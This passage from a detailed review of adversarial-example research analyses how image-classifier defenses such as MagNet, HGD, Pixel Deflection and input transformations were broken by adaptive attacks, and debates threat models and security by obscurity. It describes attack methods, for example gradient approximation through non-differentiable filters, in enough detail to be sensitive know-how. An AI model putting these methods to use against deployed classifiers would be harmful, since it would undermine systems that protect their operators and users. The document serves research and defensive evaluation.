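The dropout detector made the attacker's job harder. The attacker has to find an image that works on many versions of the network at once, which is about as hard as making one that transfers to an unknown network. Mean distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, enough that a person might begin to notice it. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered the detector the only one of the ten defenses they had not completely broken, and they thought randomization was the most promising direction for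 future work.

### The border-pixel artifact

Testing only against unaware attackers can also lead researchers to false theories about what adversarial examples are. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel used principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns. PCA orders the patterns by how much the training images vary along each, from most to least, so the late patterns account for almost none of the differences between images. They found that adversarial examples had unusually large weights on the late patterns, and proposed using those weights to detect them.

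Carlini and Wagner reproduced this on MNIST. Normal and adversarial digits did not differ in the early patterns but differed greatly in the late ones. This might suggest that adversarial examples inherently lie in directions along which normal images don't vary.

The difference between normal and adversarial images on MNIST actually came from the blank border around each digit. Border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and because they hardly vary, PCA puts the patterns that describe them last. The last 74 of the 784 patterns account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training images. A typical attack makes small changes all over the image, including the border, and a faint grey pixel there is enough to produce a large weight on a late pattern. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between normal and adversarial images.

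An attacker who knows that the detector responds to changes in the border can leave the border alone. Carlini and Wagner restricted their attack to the early patterns, and the detector missed the resulting examples. The original measurement was correct, but it described only the adversarial images that one kind of attack produces when it is free to change the border.

If adversarial examples depended on late patterns, a classifier that ignored those patterns should be very hard to fool. Carlini and Wagner tested this with a classifier that Arjun Bhagoji and colleagues had proposed, training 26 versions that kept different numbers of patterns. The best version kept 25 and took almost three times as much distortion to fool as the one that kept all 784. But these were simple fully connected networks, and almost any undefended convolutional network was both more accurate and harder to fool. Putting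 the same reduction in front of a convolutional network added no robustness.

### HGD, a denoiser that won a competition

Liao and colleagues designed the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and full-sized photographs instead of the tiny images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. HGD differs from MagNet's reformer in that it learns from adversarial examples and has another training goal.

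A standard denoiser $D$ learns to make the pixels of the cleaned image match those of the original. Liao and colleagues found that this left a small residue, which grew as it passed through the classifier's layers until it changed the answer. A denoiser trained on pixels raised accuracy only from 14.5% to 20.0% at a distortion limit of 4/255. HGD instead compares what the classifier computes from the two images:

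$$L = \big\| f_l(D(x')) - f_l(x) \big\|_1$$

Here $x$ is the original photograph, $x'$ is the attacked version, and $f_l$ is the output of the classifier's layer $l$. Liao and colleagues preferred the version in which $f_l$ is the vector of logits. With this loss, accuracy at 4/255 rose to 75.2%, one percentage point below the system's 76.2% on clean photographs. At 16/255, accuracy was still 69.2%.

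The attacker in this test ignored the denoiser, and HGD had been trained on 210,000 adversarial images from the same family of attacks, some of them made on the same classifier. HGD's output contained more pixel-level noise than the attacked image, and Liao and colleagues concluded that, besides removing noise, it also added a perturbation that pushed the classifier toward the right answer.

Athalye and Carlini broke HGD with PGD, an existing attack. HGD is an ordinary neural network with no randomness, so the denoiser and the classifier together form one longer network, and PGD can follow gradients through both. At the same limit of 4/255, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 0%, and targeted attacks succeeded every time.

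### Why the competition did not reveal this

A version of HGD had beaten 106 other teams in a contest that Google Brain ran for the NIPS conference in 2017. This entry combined four classifiers, each with its own denoiser. The denoisers were trained on the output of the last convolutional layer, which comes before the logits. The entry correctly classified 95.3% of the adversarial images made by rival teams. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) that such a contest simulates real security much better than a test by the defense's own designers. But the rules made it very difficult to attack any particular defense.

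Each attacking team submitted a program that altered clean photographs. The organizers ran all these programs on 5,000 secret photographs, with limits on the changes ranging from 4/255 to 16/255, and stored the results. They then ran every defense on the same stored images, so the attack programs never received a defense's output. The programs had to make images that would fool an "unknown classifier", and the best strategy was to attack several public networks at once and hope that the images would also fool the defenses. Attackers knew that defenses existed, so they were not strictly oblivious, but they could not adapt to a denoiser they had never seen.

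The scoring also favored defenses with rare but severe weaknesses, because it averaged over all the attacks. Judging from HGD's totals, 145 attacks counted toward its score, so even an attack that fooled it on every image would have lowered its score by only 0.7 percentage points. Kurakin and colleagues also calculated each defense's accuracy against the attack that was most effective against it. HGD's was 11.8%, and the highest was 53.6%, from a defense that finished 24th.

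The results of one baseline defense suggest how much attackers gain from having the actual network. *Ensemble adversarial training* teaches a network to resist adversarial examples made on several other networks. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), a network trained this way came first among 70 submissions in the competition's first development round, scoring 95.3%. Its designers then released it publicly. In the final round it came 56th, scoring 77.3%, and one attack reduced its accuracy to 1.9%. The winning untargeted attack made its images using eight networks, including this one. Attacks had improved in other ways between the rounds, and the organizers used different photographs, so the release may not explain the entire drop.

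Kurakin and colleagues wrote that denoising could be effective in practice against attackers who can't inspect or query the system, but that defenses of this kind had failed against attackers who knew about them. For this reason, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues changed the format of a follow-up contest so that, for each photograph, an attack could submit up to 1,000 images to a defense and see the labels it returned. They wrote in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018) that defending against generic transferred examples is "much simpler" than withstanding attacks on a specific model.

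*Guessing Smart* (2018), which took second place in the new contest's targeted attack track, reports, citing correspondence, that most of the winning defenses used variations of ensemble adversarial training and that denoisers were "notably absent". This is weak evidence that HGD's success depended on the earlier format, because nobody has said how many denoisers entered, and the new contest used smaller images and a different measure of distortion.

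### Defenses without usable gradients

Ordinary gradient descent defeated HGD because an attacker could differentiate through it. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) had anticipated this problem in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*. They wrote that attackers could easily get around differentiable defenses, so they deliberately made theirs non-differentiable. Pixel Deflection picks a random pixel and overwrites it with another from a small window around it. It does this 100 times, mostly away from the main object in the photograph, and then smooths the image with a wavelet filter, which suppresses faint fine detail.

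Prakash and colleagues tested their defense on six attacks that took no account of it. With a majority vote over ten random runs, accuracy ranged from 81.5% (against FGSM) to 98.0% (against Carlini-Wagner). These figures cover only the 76% of photographs that the classifier got right before the attack, so they are not comparable with HGD's. An unaware attacker who chose the attack that worked best on the undefended classifier would have chosen Carlini-Wagner, which cut that classifier's accuracy to 4.8% but did the least damage to the defended one. Carlini-Wagner's examples lie barely inside the wrong class, so a slight disturbance can push them back out, as with MagNet's reformer.

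Guo and colleagues also relied on operations that are hard to differentiate, and on randomness. Their two most elaborate transformations were *total variance minimization*, which keeps a random selection of pixels and fills in the rest as smoothly as possible, and *image quilting*, which rebuilds the photograph from small patches of clean ones. When they applied these to an existing classifier, it labeled 30% to 40% of adversarial images correctly, compared with 76% of untouched clean images. Cropping and rescaling did better, at 40% to 60%. After they retrained the classifier on transformed images, their best combination reached about 71% against all four attacks they tried. The attacker had made those images using the original classifier, with a distortion of 6% of the image's $L_2$ norm. When the attacker had the retrained classifier but still ignored the transformation, accuracy was at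 most about 50%.

An attacker doesn't need the exact gradient of such a filter. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, start from the fact that a filter $g$ must leave normal images looking much the same, or the classifier would stop working. So $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can pretend that the filter does nothing when computing the gradient:

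$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

At each step, the attacker runs the real filter on the current image $\hat{x}$, computes the classifier's gradient at the filtered image, and uses that gradient to change the unfiltered image. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the direction is good enough for the attack to work. If the filter is random, the attacker averages the gradient over several random draws.

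This method reduced Pixel Deflection's accuracy to 0% at a limit of 4/255. Athalye and Carlini also made targeted examples. Because the defense is random, they counted an example as successful only if it received the target label in at least nine out of ten runs, and 97% of the examples succeeded.

Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the original results for the input transformations on a different classifier, Inception v3. With a distortion of 1% of the image's norm, the smallest that Guo and colleagues had considered, the strongest transformations kept accuracy above 60% against unaware attacks. The adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 0% at the same distortion, and targeted attacks always succeeded. Quilting was expected to work because every pixel that the classifier receives comes from a clean photograph, but the attacker can influence which clean patches the defense selects. However,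 Athalye and colleagues noted that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who lacks full information about the quilting process.

They also broke the defense used by the runner-up in the 2017 competition, which randomly resizes each image and pads it with blank space. Its designers had dismissed an attack that accounted for a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". The strongest attack they tried left Inception v3 with 32.8% accuracy. An attack that averaged over the random choices reduced this to 0.0%, with a perturbation limit of about 8/255.

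These methods do not defeat every defense. Athalye and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples generated with PGD, and it remained 47% accurate under perturbations of about 8/255. Its designers had already tested it against attackers who knew all its parameters, and the new attacks did not contradict their claims.

The table compares each defense only with itself. The rows use different measures (detection rate, accuracy on all images, and accuracy on images originally classified correctly), so they don't rank the defenses.

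| Defense | Images | Against unaware attackers | Against attackers who know the defense | Distortion in the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class (Grosse) | MNIST | 98.5% detected | Attack succeeds 100% of the time | Mean $L_2$ up from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Separate detector network (Gong) | MNIST | 98% detected | Attack succeeds 100% of the time | Mean $L_2$ up from 2.05 to 2.31 |
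| Detector on internal layers (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 99% detected on simple attacks; 81% on Carlini-Wagner, with 28% false alarms | Completely defeated; no rate given | Mean $L_2$ up from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Dropout uncertainty (Feinman) | MNIST | 75% detected | Attack succeeds 98% of the time | Mean $L_2$ up from 2.05 to 3.68 |
| 3-by-3 blur (Li) | MNIST | 80% of low-confidence examples corrected | No added robustness | No increase |
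| HGD | ImageNet | 75.2% accuracy | 0% accuracy | $L_\infty$ limit of 4/255, as in the unaware test |
| Pixel Deflection | ImageNet | 81.5% to 98.0% accuracy on images first classified correctly | 0% accuracy | $L_\infty$ limit of 4/255 |
| Strongest input transformations (Guo) | ImageNet | Over 60% accuracy | 0% accuracy | 1% of the image's $L_2$ norm, as in the unaware test |

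## Did the attacks respect the threat models that the defenses stated?

An attack can refute the claim that a defense's authors made, or it can leave the claim true but show that it is too narrow to be of much use. Which it does depends on the threat model, the authors' statement of which attackers the defense should stop. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities (usually a distortion limit) and knowledge. It adds that without a threat model, a claim about a defense is often either impossible or trivially easy to falsify.

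Write $T$ for the set of attacks that the threat model allows, and $\text{RA}_a(d)$ for the robust accuracy of the defended system $d$ under attack $a$. A security claim then has the form

$$\text{RA}_a(d) \geq r \quad \text{for every } a \in T$$

An attack that pushes accuracy below $r$ refutes the claim only if it belongs to $T$. Otherwise, it shows only that the claim doesn't extend to that attack. A table of experimental results is a much weaker claim, because $T$ is only the list of attacks that the authors ran. A new attack can't refute such a table, although a failed replication can cast doubt on it.

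Some of the disputed claims have two readings, and the verdict depends on which one a reader adopts:

| Claim | Attack | Inside the threat model? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet stops grey-box attackers | Copied autoencoders | Yes | Refuted |
| MagNet stops "blackbox" attackers, defined as those without its parameters | Copied autoencoders | Yes | Refuted |
| MagNet stops "blackbox" attackers, meaning those who ignore it | EAD | Yes | Refuted on MNIST, less certain on CIFAR-10 |
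| HGD stops "white-box" attackers, in the usual sense | PGD through the denoiser | Yes | Refuted |
| HGD stops "white-box" attackers, in the sense of its footnote | PGD through the denoiser | No | Stands, but narrow |
| Input transformations stop many "gray-box" attacks by unaware attackers | Adaptive attack | No | Stands, but narrow |
| Input transformations are hard to attack even for someone who knows them | Adaptive attack | Yes | Refuted |

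### MagNet fails on either reading

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, acknowledge that Meng and Chen did not argue that MagNet was robust to white-box attacks, and they interpret the claim as being about a grey-box attacker. Carlini and Wagner's attack used only copies of the autoencoders, never the defender's, so it stayed within the grey-box threat model as Meng and Chen defined it.

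The attack also fits the rest of the threat model. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks were harder than Meng and Chen's untargeted ones. They needed more distortion than attacks on the undefended classifier, but Meng and Chen had set no distortion limit and had written only that adversarial examples should look the same to a person as the originals.

Read literally, Meng and Chen's definition of "blackbox" means that the same attack refutes their "blackbox" claim too. The definition requires only that the attacker not know the defense's parameters, so every grey-box attacker is also a "blackbox" attacker. Meng and Chen presumably meant only attackers who ignored MagNet, since they would otherwise have had little reason to separate "blackbox" from grey-box attackers. Carlini and Wagner's attacker knew too much to count as "blackbox" in that narrower sense. But Lu and colleagues assumed an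 attacker who was completely unaware of MagNet, and most of their EAD examples still evaded the defense.

Meng and Chen's threat model allows EAD to penalize $L_1$ distortion, although they tested $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks. They chose those norms because nobody agreed on the best one, and they did not restrict the attacker to them. Their threat model also assumes that the defense knows nothing about how the attacker makes the examples, so it allows a new algorithm.

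MagNet came with no $L_\infty$ limit on perturbations, but the same kind of attack can fall outside the threat model of a defense that has one. In 2017, Sharma and Chen used $L_1$-based examples against the adversarially trained network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which had a stated $L_\infty$ limit. Carlini and colleagues cite this as useful work that explicitly stepped outside the original threat model.

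The case against the "blackbox" claim is weaker on CIFAR-10. EAD's headline success rate there depended on a confidence setting that an unaware attacker could have found only by luck, and Lu and colleagues' retrained MagNet was already much weaker than the published one. The setting mattered less on MNIST, where Hsu and colleagues found that EAD with $\beta = 0.1$ mostly failed at a confidence of 0 but got at least two thirds of the images past MagNet at every setting they tested from 5 to 40.

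The notes accompanying Meng and Chen's demo code make a narrower claim, describing a black-box defense against the Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack at various confidence levels. Neither new attack refutes this claim, but Lu and colleagues' failure to reproduce the results raises doubts about it, especially on CIFAR-10.

### Was the first attacker "much stronger"?

Lu and colleagues write that Carlini and Wagner used a "much stronger threat model" than theirs, because Carlini and Wagner had to know that MagNet relies on autoencoders and modified their attack accordingly. An unaware attacker running the original Carlini-Wagner attack would still have failed most of the time on MNIST. Lu and colleagues therefore say their result shows that MagNet can be bypassed under substantially weaker assumptions.

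This comparison of what the two attackers knew is fair, but it can give the false impression that Carlini and Wagner went outside MagNet's stated threat model. Meng and Chen had themselves proposed a grey-box attacker that knows about the autoencoders. Lu and colleagues' separate refutation holds even if MagNet's only serious claim was about attackers who don't know the defense exists.

EAD also used more $L_2$ distortion, so the first attacker was not stronger in every respect. Carlini and Wagner don't report trying autoencoders with a different design, so it is unclear how much of the grey-box attacker's knowledge they needed.

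Carlini and Wagner's attacks on the other two defenses in the same paper are harder to judge, because both attacks used the defense's exact parameters. "Efficient Defenses" claimed that attacks would become visible. Carlini and Wagner addressed that claim directly with measured distortions and sample images, though they didn't test human viewers. They report that the APE-GAN paper claimed robustness to a wide range of attacks, but they don't report what it assumed the attacker knew. Their account therefore doesn't establish whether the attack on APE-GAN stayed within its threat model.

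### HGD and its footnote

Liao and colleagues claim in their abstract that HGD makes a classifier more robust than ensemble adversarial training does, against both white-box and black-box attacks. In their conclusion, they call the method "very robust" against both. If "white-box" has its usual meaning, the PGD attack through the denoiser refuted the claim of white-box robustness by reducing accuracy to zero at a distortion limit of 4/255. Athalye and Carlini describe this limit as stricter than those in the original papers, but Liao and colleagues had already tested HGD at both 4/255 and 16/255.

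In a footnote to the description of their test images, Liao and colleagues write that their white-box attacks "should be called oblivious attacks" in Carlini and Wagner's terms. They therefore claim only that HGD stops attackers who have the classifier and ignore the denoiser, which the PGD attack does not refute. Athalye and Carlini knew they were testing a different attacker, since they quote the footnote before explaining their choice. Because they quote it, Liao and colleagues must have written the footnote before the attack appeared, not in response to it.

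Still, the footnote is easy to miss, and neither the abstract nor the conclusion includes the qualification. In the main text, Liao and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker makes the examples on the target model or on a model that contains it. They evidently meant groups of networks, but a denoiser joined to a classifier also contains the target model, so their definition, read literally, covers the attack that broke HGD.

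The comparison with ensemble adversarial training has a related problem. Liao and colleagues generated the "white-box" images using ordinary networks, not the adversarially trained network in the comparison, so neither defense faced an attacker who had optimized against it. The comparison treats both defenses alike, but it can't support a claim about white-box robustness in the usual sense.

Liao and colleagues also considered white-box attacks less likely in real systems, and so thought that defending against black-box attacks had "more practical meaning". In their black-box test, the attacker used Inception v4, a different network from the target, to make the adversarial images. HGD raised accuracy from 61.2% to 75.1% at 4/255, and from 41.0% to 72.2% at 16/255.

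These results stand and are relevant to an operator who keeps a privately trained classifier secret. The argument is weaker for the system that Liao and colleagues tested, because it used a standard pre-trained Inception v3 that an attacker could download. They also released trained versions of the denoiser, which let Athalye and Carlini attack it directly.

Athalye and Carlini gave several reasons for testing a white-box attacker anyway:

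- A serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place and would try to get around it.
- Many earlier schemes already achieved security against oblivious attackers, so one more adds little.
- In their experience, schemes that fail against white-box attackers also tend to fail against black-box ones.

The last reason is the most direct answer to Liao and colleagues. Athalye and Carlini's note does not include a black-box attack on HGD, so this reason rests on experience with other defenses. Keeping MagNet's parameters secret, for example, gave it little protection. The second reason overstates how secure the earlier schemes were. Six of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested did much worse than advertised against an oblivious attacker, and an oblivious attacker later defeated MagNet too. Such schemes had withstood only the oblivious attacks tried on them, which does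 not show that they were secure against oblivious attackers in general.

### "Gray-box" results and a broader promise

Guo and colleagues state in their main text that their "gray-box" adversary is unaware of the defense. Their abstract reports that their best defense eliminated 60% of gray-box attacks. An attack designed around the image transformation falls outside that threat model, so its success would not contradict the 60% figure.

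They also stated a broader aim, which was a defense that would remain effective when the adversary has information about it. They argued that a complex, random filter that is hard to differentiate makes the system difficult to attack "even when the adversary knows both" the classifier and the filter. They criticized some earlier defenses because an adversary could alter the attack to get around them, but they never tested their own filters against such an adversary. When other researchers did, accuracy fell to zero, which refutes the claim that the defense works against an adversary who knows about it.

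In one passage, Guo and colleagues call cropping, total variance minimization and quilting "fairly robust defenses in the white-box setting". But the experiment gave the attacker only the retrained classifier, not the transformation, and the section is headed "Gray Box". The phrase is probably a slip, but a reader who took it literally would wrongly believe that the experiment had tested white-box robustness.

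Guo and colleagues also compared their filters with ensemble adversarial training, but this time the two defenses faced different attackers. The attack on the adversarially trained network used the full network, while the attack on their own system left out the transformation. Against DeepFool, their combination of filters kept 51.51% accuracy and the adversarially trained network kept 1.84%. They acknowledged that the attacker's ignorance was "advantageous to our defenses", but said they were also at a disadvantage because ensemble adversarial training assumes some prior knowledge of the attacks. The comparison can't show which defense is more secure, because the difference in what the attackers knew could account for much of the gap.

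### Can a threat model be respected and rejected at once?

The 2019 guide contains two rules that seem to conflict. The first is that an attack must stay within the defense's stated threat model. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense whose authors claim robustness to $L_2$ changes of up to 1.5. Fooling it with $L_\infty$ changes below 0.1 is useful research, because it suggests that the defense may have limited practical value, but it "is not a break of the defense".

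The second rule is that there is "no justification" for studying a zero-knowledge threat model. Stopping such an attacker is "an absolute bare-minimum" and in no way suggests that a defense will withstand other attacks. If a paper openly claims security only against unaware attackers, an adaptive attack can't break its defense under the first rule, but the paper's choice of threat model still violates the second.

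The rules are compatible if the first is used to decide whether an attack refutes a claim and the second to decide whether the claim was worth making. On this reading, HGD's footnoted claim was not refuted, but it was not worth making. Athalye and Carlini, who both co-wrote the guide, had mostly described HGD this way a year earlier. They call it "not effective in the white-box threat model" in their introduction, but simply ineffective in their abstract.

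Carlini and colleagues' argument for accepting unrealistic limits on distortion doesn't explain why unrealistic limits on an attacker's knowledge are unacceptable. They concede that norm limits on distortion do not match real threats well, but they defend them because a system that fails under such a limit will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. The same is true of oblivious attacks, because a defense that fails against an attacker who is unaware of it also fails against an informed one.

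A better reason is that a distortion limit defines a fixed set of images. The defended system has a definite worst case within that set, and better attacks come closer to finding it. An attacker's ignorance defines no comparable worst case, because many nearby images fool the bare classifier and being unaware of the defense doesn't determine which one the attacker will pick. Neither the Carlini-Wagner attacker nor the EAD attacker knew about MagNet, yet their best success rates on MNIST were 10% and 90% respectively. Defining the worst case over all images that fool the bare classifier doesn't solve this, because picking the one that also fools the defense is an adaptive attack. A claim to stop "unaware attackers" therefore means little until the authors list the attacks they mean.

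The second rule allows evaluations that aren't white-box. Carlini and colleagues accept that protecting a spam filter from outsiders who can't access the model calls for a different evaluation than studying the worst-case behavior of a self-driving car. They also allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret. But they don't allow any evaluation to assume that the attacker has not adapted to the defense.

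Taken literally, "no justification" is still too strong. The guide mentions with approval that Carlini and Wagner had used the zero-knowledge attacker to show that some detectors failed even against this weak opponent. It also cites Lu and colleagues' work among the studies that exposed faulty evaluations, and their attack on MagNet used the same threat model. Testing against this attacker is useful for showing that a defense fails, so the objection makes sense only against researchers who present a defense's success in such a test as evidence of security.

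According to the guide, Carlini and Wagner "now regret not making this explicit" in their study of ten detectors, and discourage others from citing the study to support the zero-knowledge threat model. Their regret is understandable, since a named category in a well-known paper can look like an accepted standard. But the name also made honest disclosure easier. Liao and colleagues used it correctly, and an attentive reader can see from their footnote exactly how weak the test was.

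### Replies from the defenses' authors

The researchers who proposed MagNet, HGD and the input transformations do not appear to have published a rebuttal. Meng came closest to a public response by helping Lu and colleagues train MagNet and suggesting stronger versions for them to attack. This fits the end of the MagNet paper, where Meng and Chen hoped their results would motivate research on more powerful attacks as well as better defenses.

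Athalye and Carlini thank the HGD paper's first author, Fangzhou Liao, and the Pixel Deflection paper's first author, Aaditya Prakash, for discussing their defenses, but do not report what either said. In May 2018, after the attack appeared, Liao and colleagues posted a revised version of their paper. It keeps both the white-box claims and the footnote, and does not cite the attack or respond to it. The team's code repository, TSAIL's *Guided-Denoise*, contains no response either.

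Guo and colleagues wrote that they intended to investigate attacks "specifically designed to circumvent" their transformations. Their paper did not include such a test, but their plan to run one suggests that they did not regard these attacks as outside their threat model.

Researchers who did not respond to the attacks did not necessarily agree with them, since researchers often move on to other projects. Liao and colleagues had the best grounds for complaint, because their footnote had described the test accurately before anyone attacked HGD. They could have correctly replied that the PGD attack did not invalidate their oblivious results, but that would have meant giving up the white-box claim in their abstract, at least as most readers would understand it.

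## Can a defense count as secure because attackers do not know it?

MagNet, HGD and the image filters were published, some with code, and only the attackers in the tests did not know about them. An operator could still install one without telling anyone and hope that attackers don't find out. *Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity* (Fidel, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes any defense that can't handle adaptive attacks as essentially "security by obscurity", because it depends on keeping part of the mechanism hidden. Security researchers mostly use that phrase as a criticism, for reasons that go back to military ciphers.

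### Why security engineers assume an open design

Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. An army has to teach the method to many people and can't quickly replace it, so one captured manual could expose every message. A key is short, few people need it, and the army can change it overnight.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, shortened this in the 1940s to "the enemy knows the system". He thought the assumption pessimistic but realistic in the long run, because an enemy eventually works out any system in regular use. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made open design one of their principles for protecting computer systems. They added that outsiders can review a published mechanism without weakening it, whereas each reviewer of a secret one might leak it.

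Review matters a great deal for adversarial-example defenses. Few come with a proof, so the main evidence that one works is that skilled people have tried and failed to break it. An operator who had invented HGD and kept it secret could have gone on believing the 75% figure.

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues adopts Kerckhoffs' principle for machine learning, even when the attacker lacks the model's parameters.

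### Which secrets are legitimate?

Kerckhoffs' principle still lets the defender keep a key secret. According to Carlini and colleagues, a legitimate secret should have at least two properties. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to learn anything about it by querying the system.

A hidden design is a poor substitute for a secret key. Replacing it means inventing another defense, and attackers can discover it. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) notes that attackers identify preprocessing defenses by using some queries for reconnaissance. There are also few candidates. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of papers and found 211 that described clearly different image defenses and had public code. Hiding which of the 211 is running amounts to using a key of less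 than eight bits.

MagNet's trained autoencoders do better on replacement, because the defender can simply train new ones. As for extraction, Carlini and Wagner never needed it, because attacking their own copies was enough. So a useful secret needs something beyond the two properties, which is that an attacker without it should find the attack hard. Write $K$ for the secret and $d_K$ for the defended system that uses it. An attacker who knows everything except $K$ can choose one image that fools the system with probability

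$$v(x) = \max_{x' \in B} \; \Pr_K\big[\, d_K(x') \notin \{y, \perp\} \,\big]$$

The secret protects the image $x$ only if $v(x)$ is small. For a good cipher, the corresponding chance of guessing the key is negligible. For MagNet, $v(x)$ was evidently close to 1 for most MNIST digits, since the attack using copies succeeded on 99% of them.

Carlini and colleagues accept secret randomness if the defender draws it fresh for each input and the distribution is public. Each draw replaces the last, and old draws reveal nothing about new ones. They contrast this with adding the same random vector $r$ to the network's output every time. An attacker who can work out the expected output $Z(x)$ can subtract it from the observed output $Z(x) + r$ to recover $r$.

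A defense can legitimately keep fresh random values secret and still fail. Randomized smoothing draws new values for every image and keeps $v$ small within a proven distance. Random resizing and padding also drew new values for every image, but an attack that averaged over the draws reduced accuracy to zero.

### Defenses with an explicit key

Meng and Chen only compared MagNet's autoencoders to cipher keys, but other researchers have built defenses around an actual key. The defense in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) divides each image into blocks and shuffles the pixels of every block in the same secret order. This order is the key, and it stays on the operator's server. The classifier trains on shuffled images, so the operator has to shuffle new images the same way before classifying them. A block of $n$ pixels has $n!$ possible orders. For 16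 pixels, that is about $2.1 \times 10^{13}$, roughly as many as a 44-bit key would give.

*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) extends the idea to a general family of keyed transformations. *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2022) includes one that uses the key to choose which pixel values to turn into their negatives. The 2020 paper claims that as long as the key stays secret, an attacker "will not obtain any useful information on the model", so attacks will be ineffective.

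That can't be quite right for a system that answers queries. Each label is information about the model, and some attacks need nothing else.

Replacing the key is also much harder than changing a password. The operator can generate a new key instantly, but then has to retrain the classifier, because it was trained on images transformed with the old key.

The designers did test attackers who adapt. In the pixel-shuffling test, the attacker had the classifier but not the key, and shuffled the image with a randomly guessed key, ran PGD on the result, and undid the shuffle. The designers also tested the later block-wise scheme against an attack using 30 keys and another that trained a substitute model.

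Random guesses are a weak test of pixel shuffling. Whatever the block size, a random order puts on average only one pixel per block in the right place, so nearly all of the perturbation is scrambled. But a guess that differs from the real key by a single swap would put 14 of 16 pixels in the right place, and most of the perturbation should survive. With a good cipher, an almost correct key is as useless as any other wrong key, but an attacker who has the classifier might be able to approach the pixel-shuffling key in steps, checking each guess by how accurately the classifier labels ordinary photographs shuffled with it. If that works, the key is much easier to find than its 44-bit length implies.

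### The case for attackers with limited ingenuity

*Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) makes a thoughtful case for obscurity, though it is not about image classifiers. The computer scientist Dusko Pavlovic starts with how cryptographers have changed their assumptions about the attacker. Shannon wanted security against someone with unlimited computing power. In the 1970s, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman instead assumed an attacker who can do only a feasible amount of computation, which led to modern cryptography. But cryptographers still assume that the attacker will find any feasible attack. Pavlovic calls this attacker an "omnipotent programmer" and asks why we should assume unlimited ingenuity when we don't assume unlimited computing power.

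Pavlovic gives the example of a bank account that nobody can break into without producing a proof that P ≠ NP, the best-known conjecture in computer science. Most computer scientists believe that such a proof exists, so in principle an attack exists too. But nobody has found a proof, and there is a million-dollar prize for one. He argues that the account could safely hold a million dollars, because a thief would leave behind a proof worth more than the money.

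To make this precise, he proposes measuring how hard it is to derive an attack $A$ from the code of a system $S$:

$$\mathcal{D}(S,A) = \min\big\{\, T(p,S) \;:\; p(S) = A,\; p \text{ as short as possible} \,\big\}$$

Here $p$ is a program that takes the system's code and outputs the attack, and $T$ is its running time. Requiring $p$ to be short excludes programs that already contain the attack and just print it. A system is "logically secure" if $\mathcal{D}(S,A)$ is large for every attack on it.

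Pavlovic argues that a system can be protected by the difficulty of inventing an attack, even when its design is fully visible. This is a serious idea, but it doesn't support hiding a defense. He assumes that the attacker has the system's code, because reverse engineering is usually easy. A program is harder to hide than a secret key because it must still run while staying unreadable.

There is also no general way to compute $\mathcal{D}$, so a defender can't show that it is large. It seems to have been small for MagNet and HGD, since existing attacks or variations on them broke both.

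### What real attackers do

A more practical argument is that real attackers rarely use attacks as sophisticated as those in these papers. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) write in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics, and that practitioners have therefore not prioritized defenses against adversarial examples.

In a 2023 talk about this work, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incidents caused by adversarial examples. They also examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone. The vast majority of these samples were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a few that the researchers examined more closely used tricks known for decades.

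The phishing data, however, include only pages close to the detector's decision boundary, which experts then reviewed by hand. The sample would therefore miss any page that an attacker had optimized well enough for the detector to confidently call it harmless. On one of their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Other researchers have reached similar views. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, based on a survey of 271 practitioners, found that all the threat models it examined apply in practice, but that research often gives attackers information they would not normally have. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that resource-intensive defenses against gradient-based attacks bring little benefit to systems that detect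 network intrusions, because outsiders can't see the model's gradients and the system isn't built to answer their queries.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue in economic terms that any attack will succeed given enough resources, so a defense should aim to make attacking too expensive. They conclude that even defenses that work only against attackers with limited knowledge have value, because such attackers are more common.

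A small calculation shows when that reasoning holds. Suppose an unaware attack succeeds with probability $p$ and an adapted one with probability $q$. Each success is worth $G$, and working out the adapted attack costs $A$ once. Over $n$ attempts, adapting pays if

$$n\,(q-p)\,G > A$$

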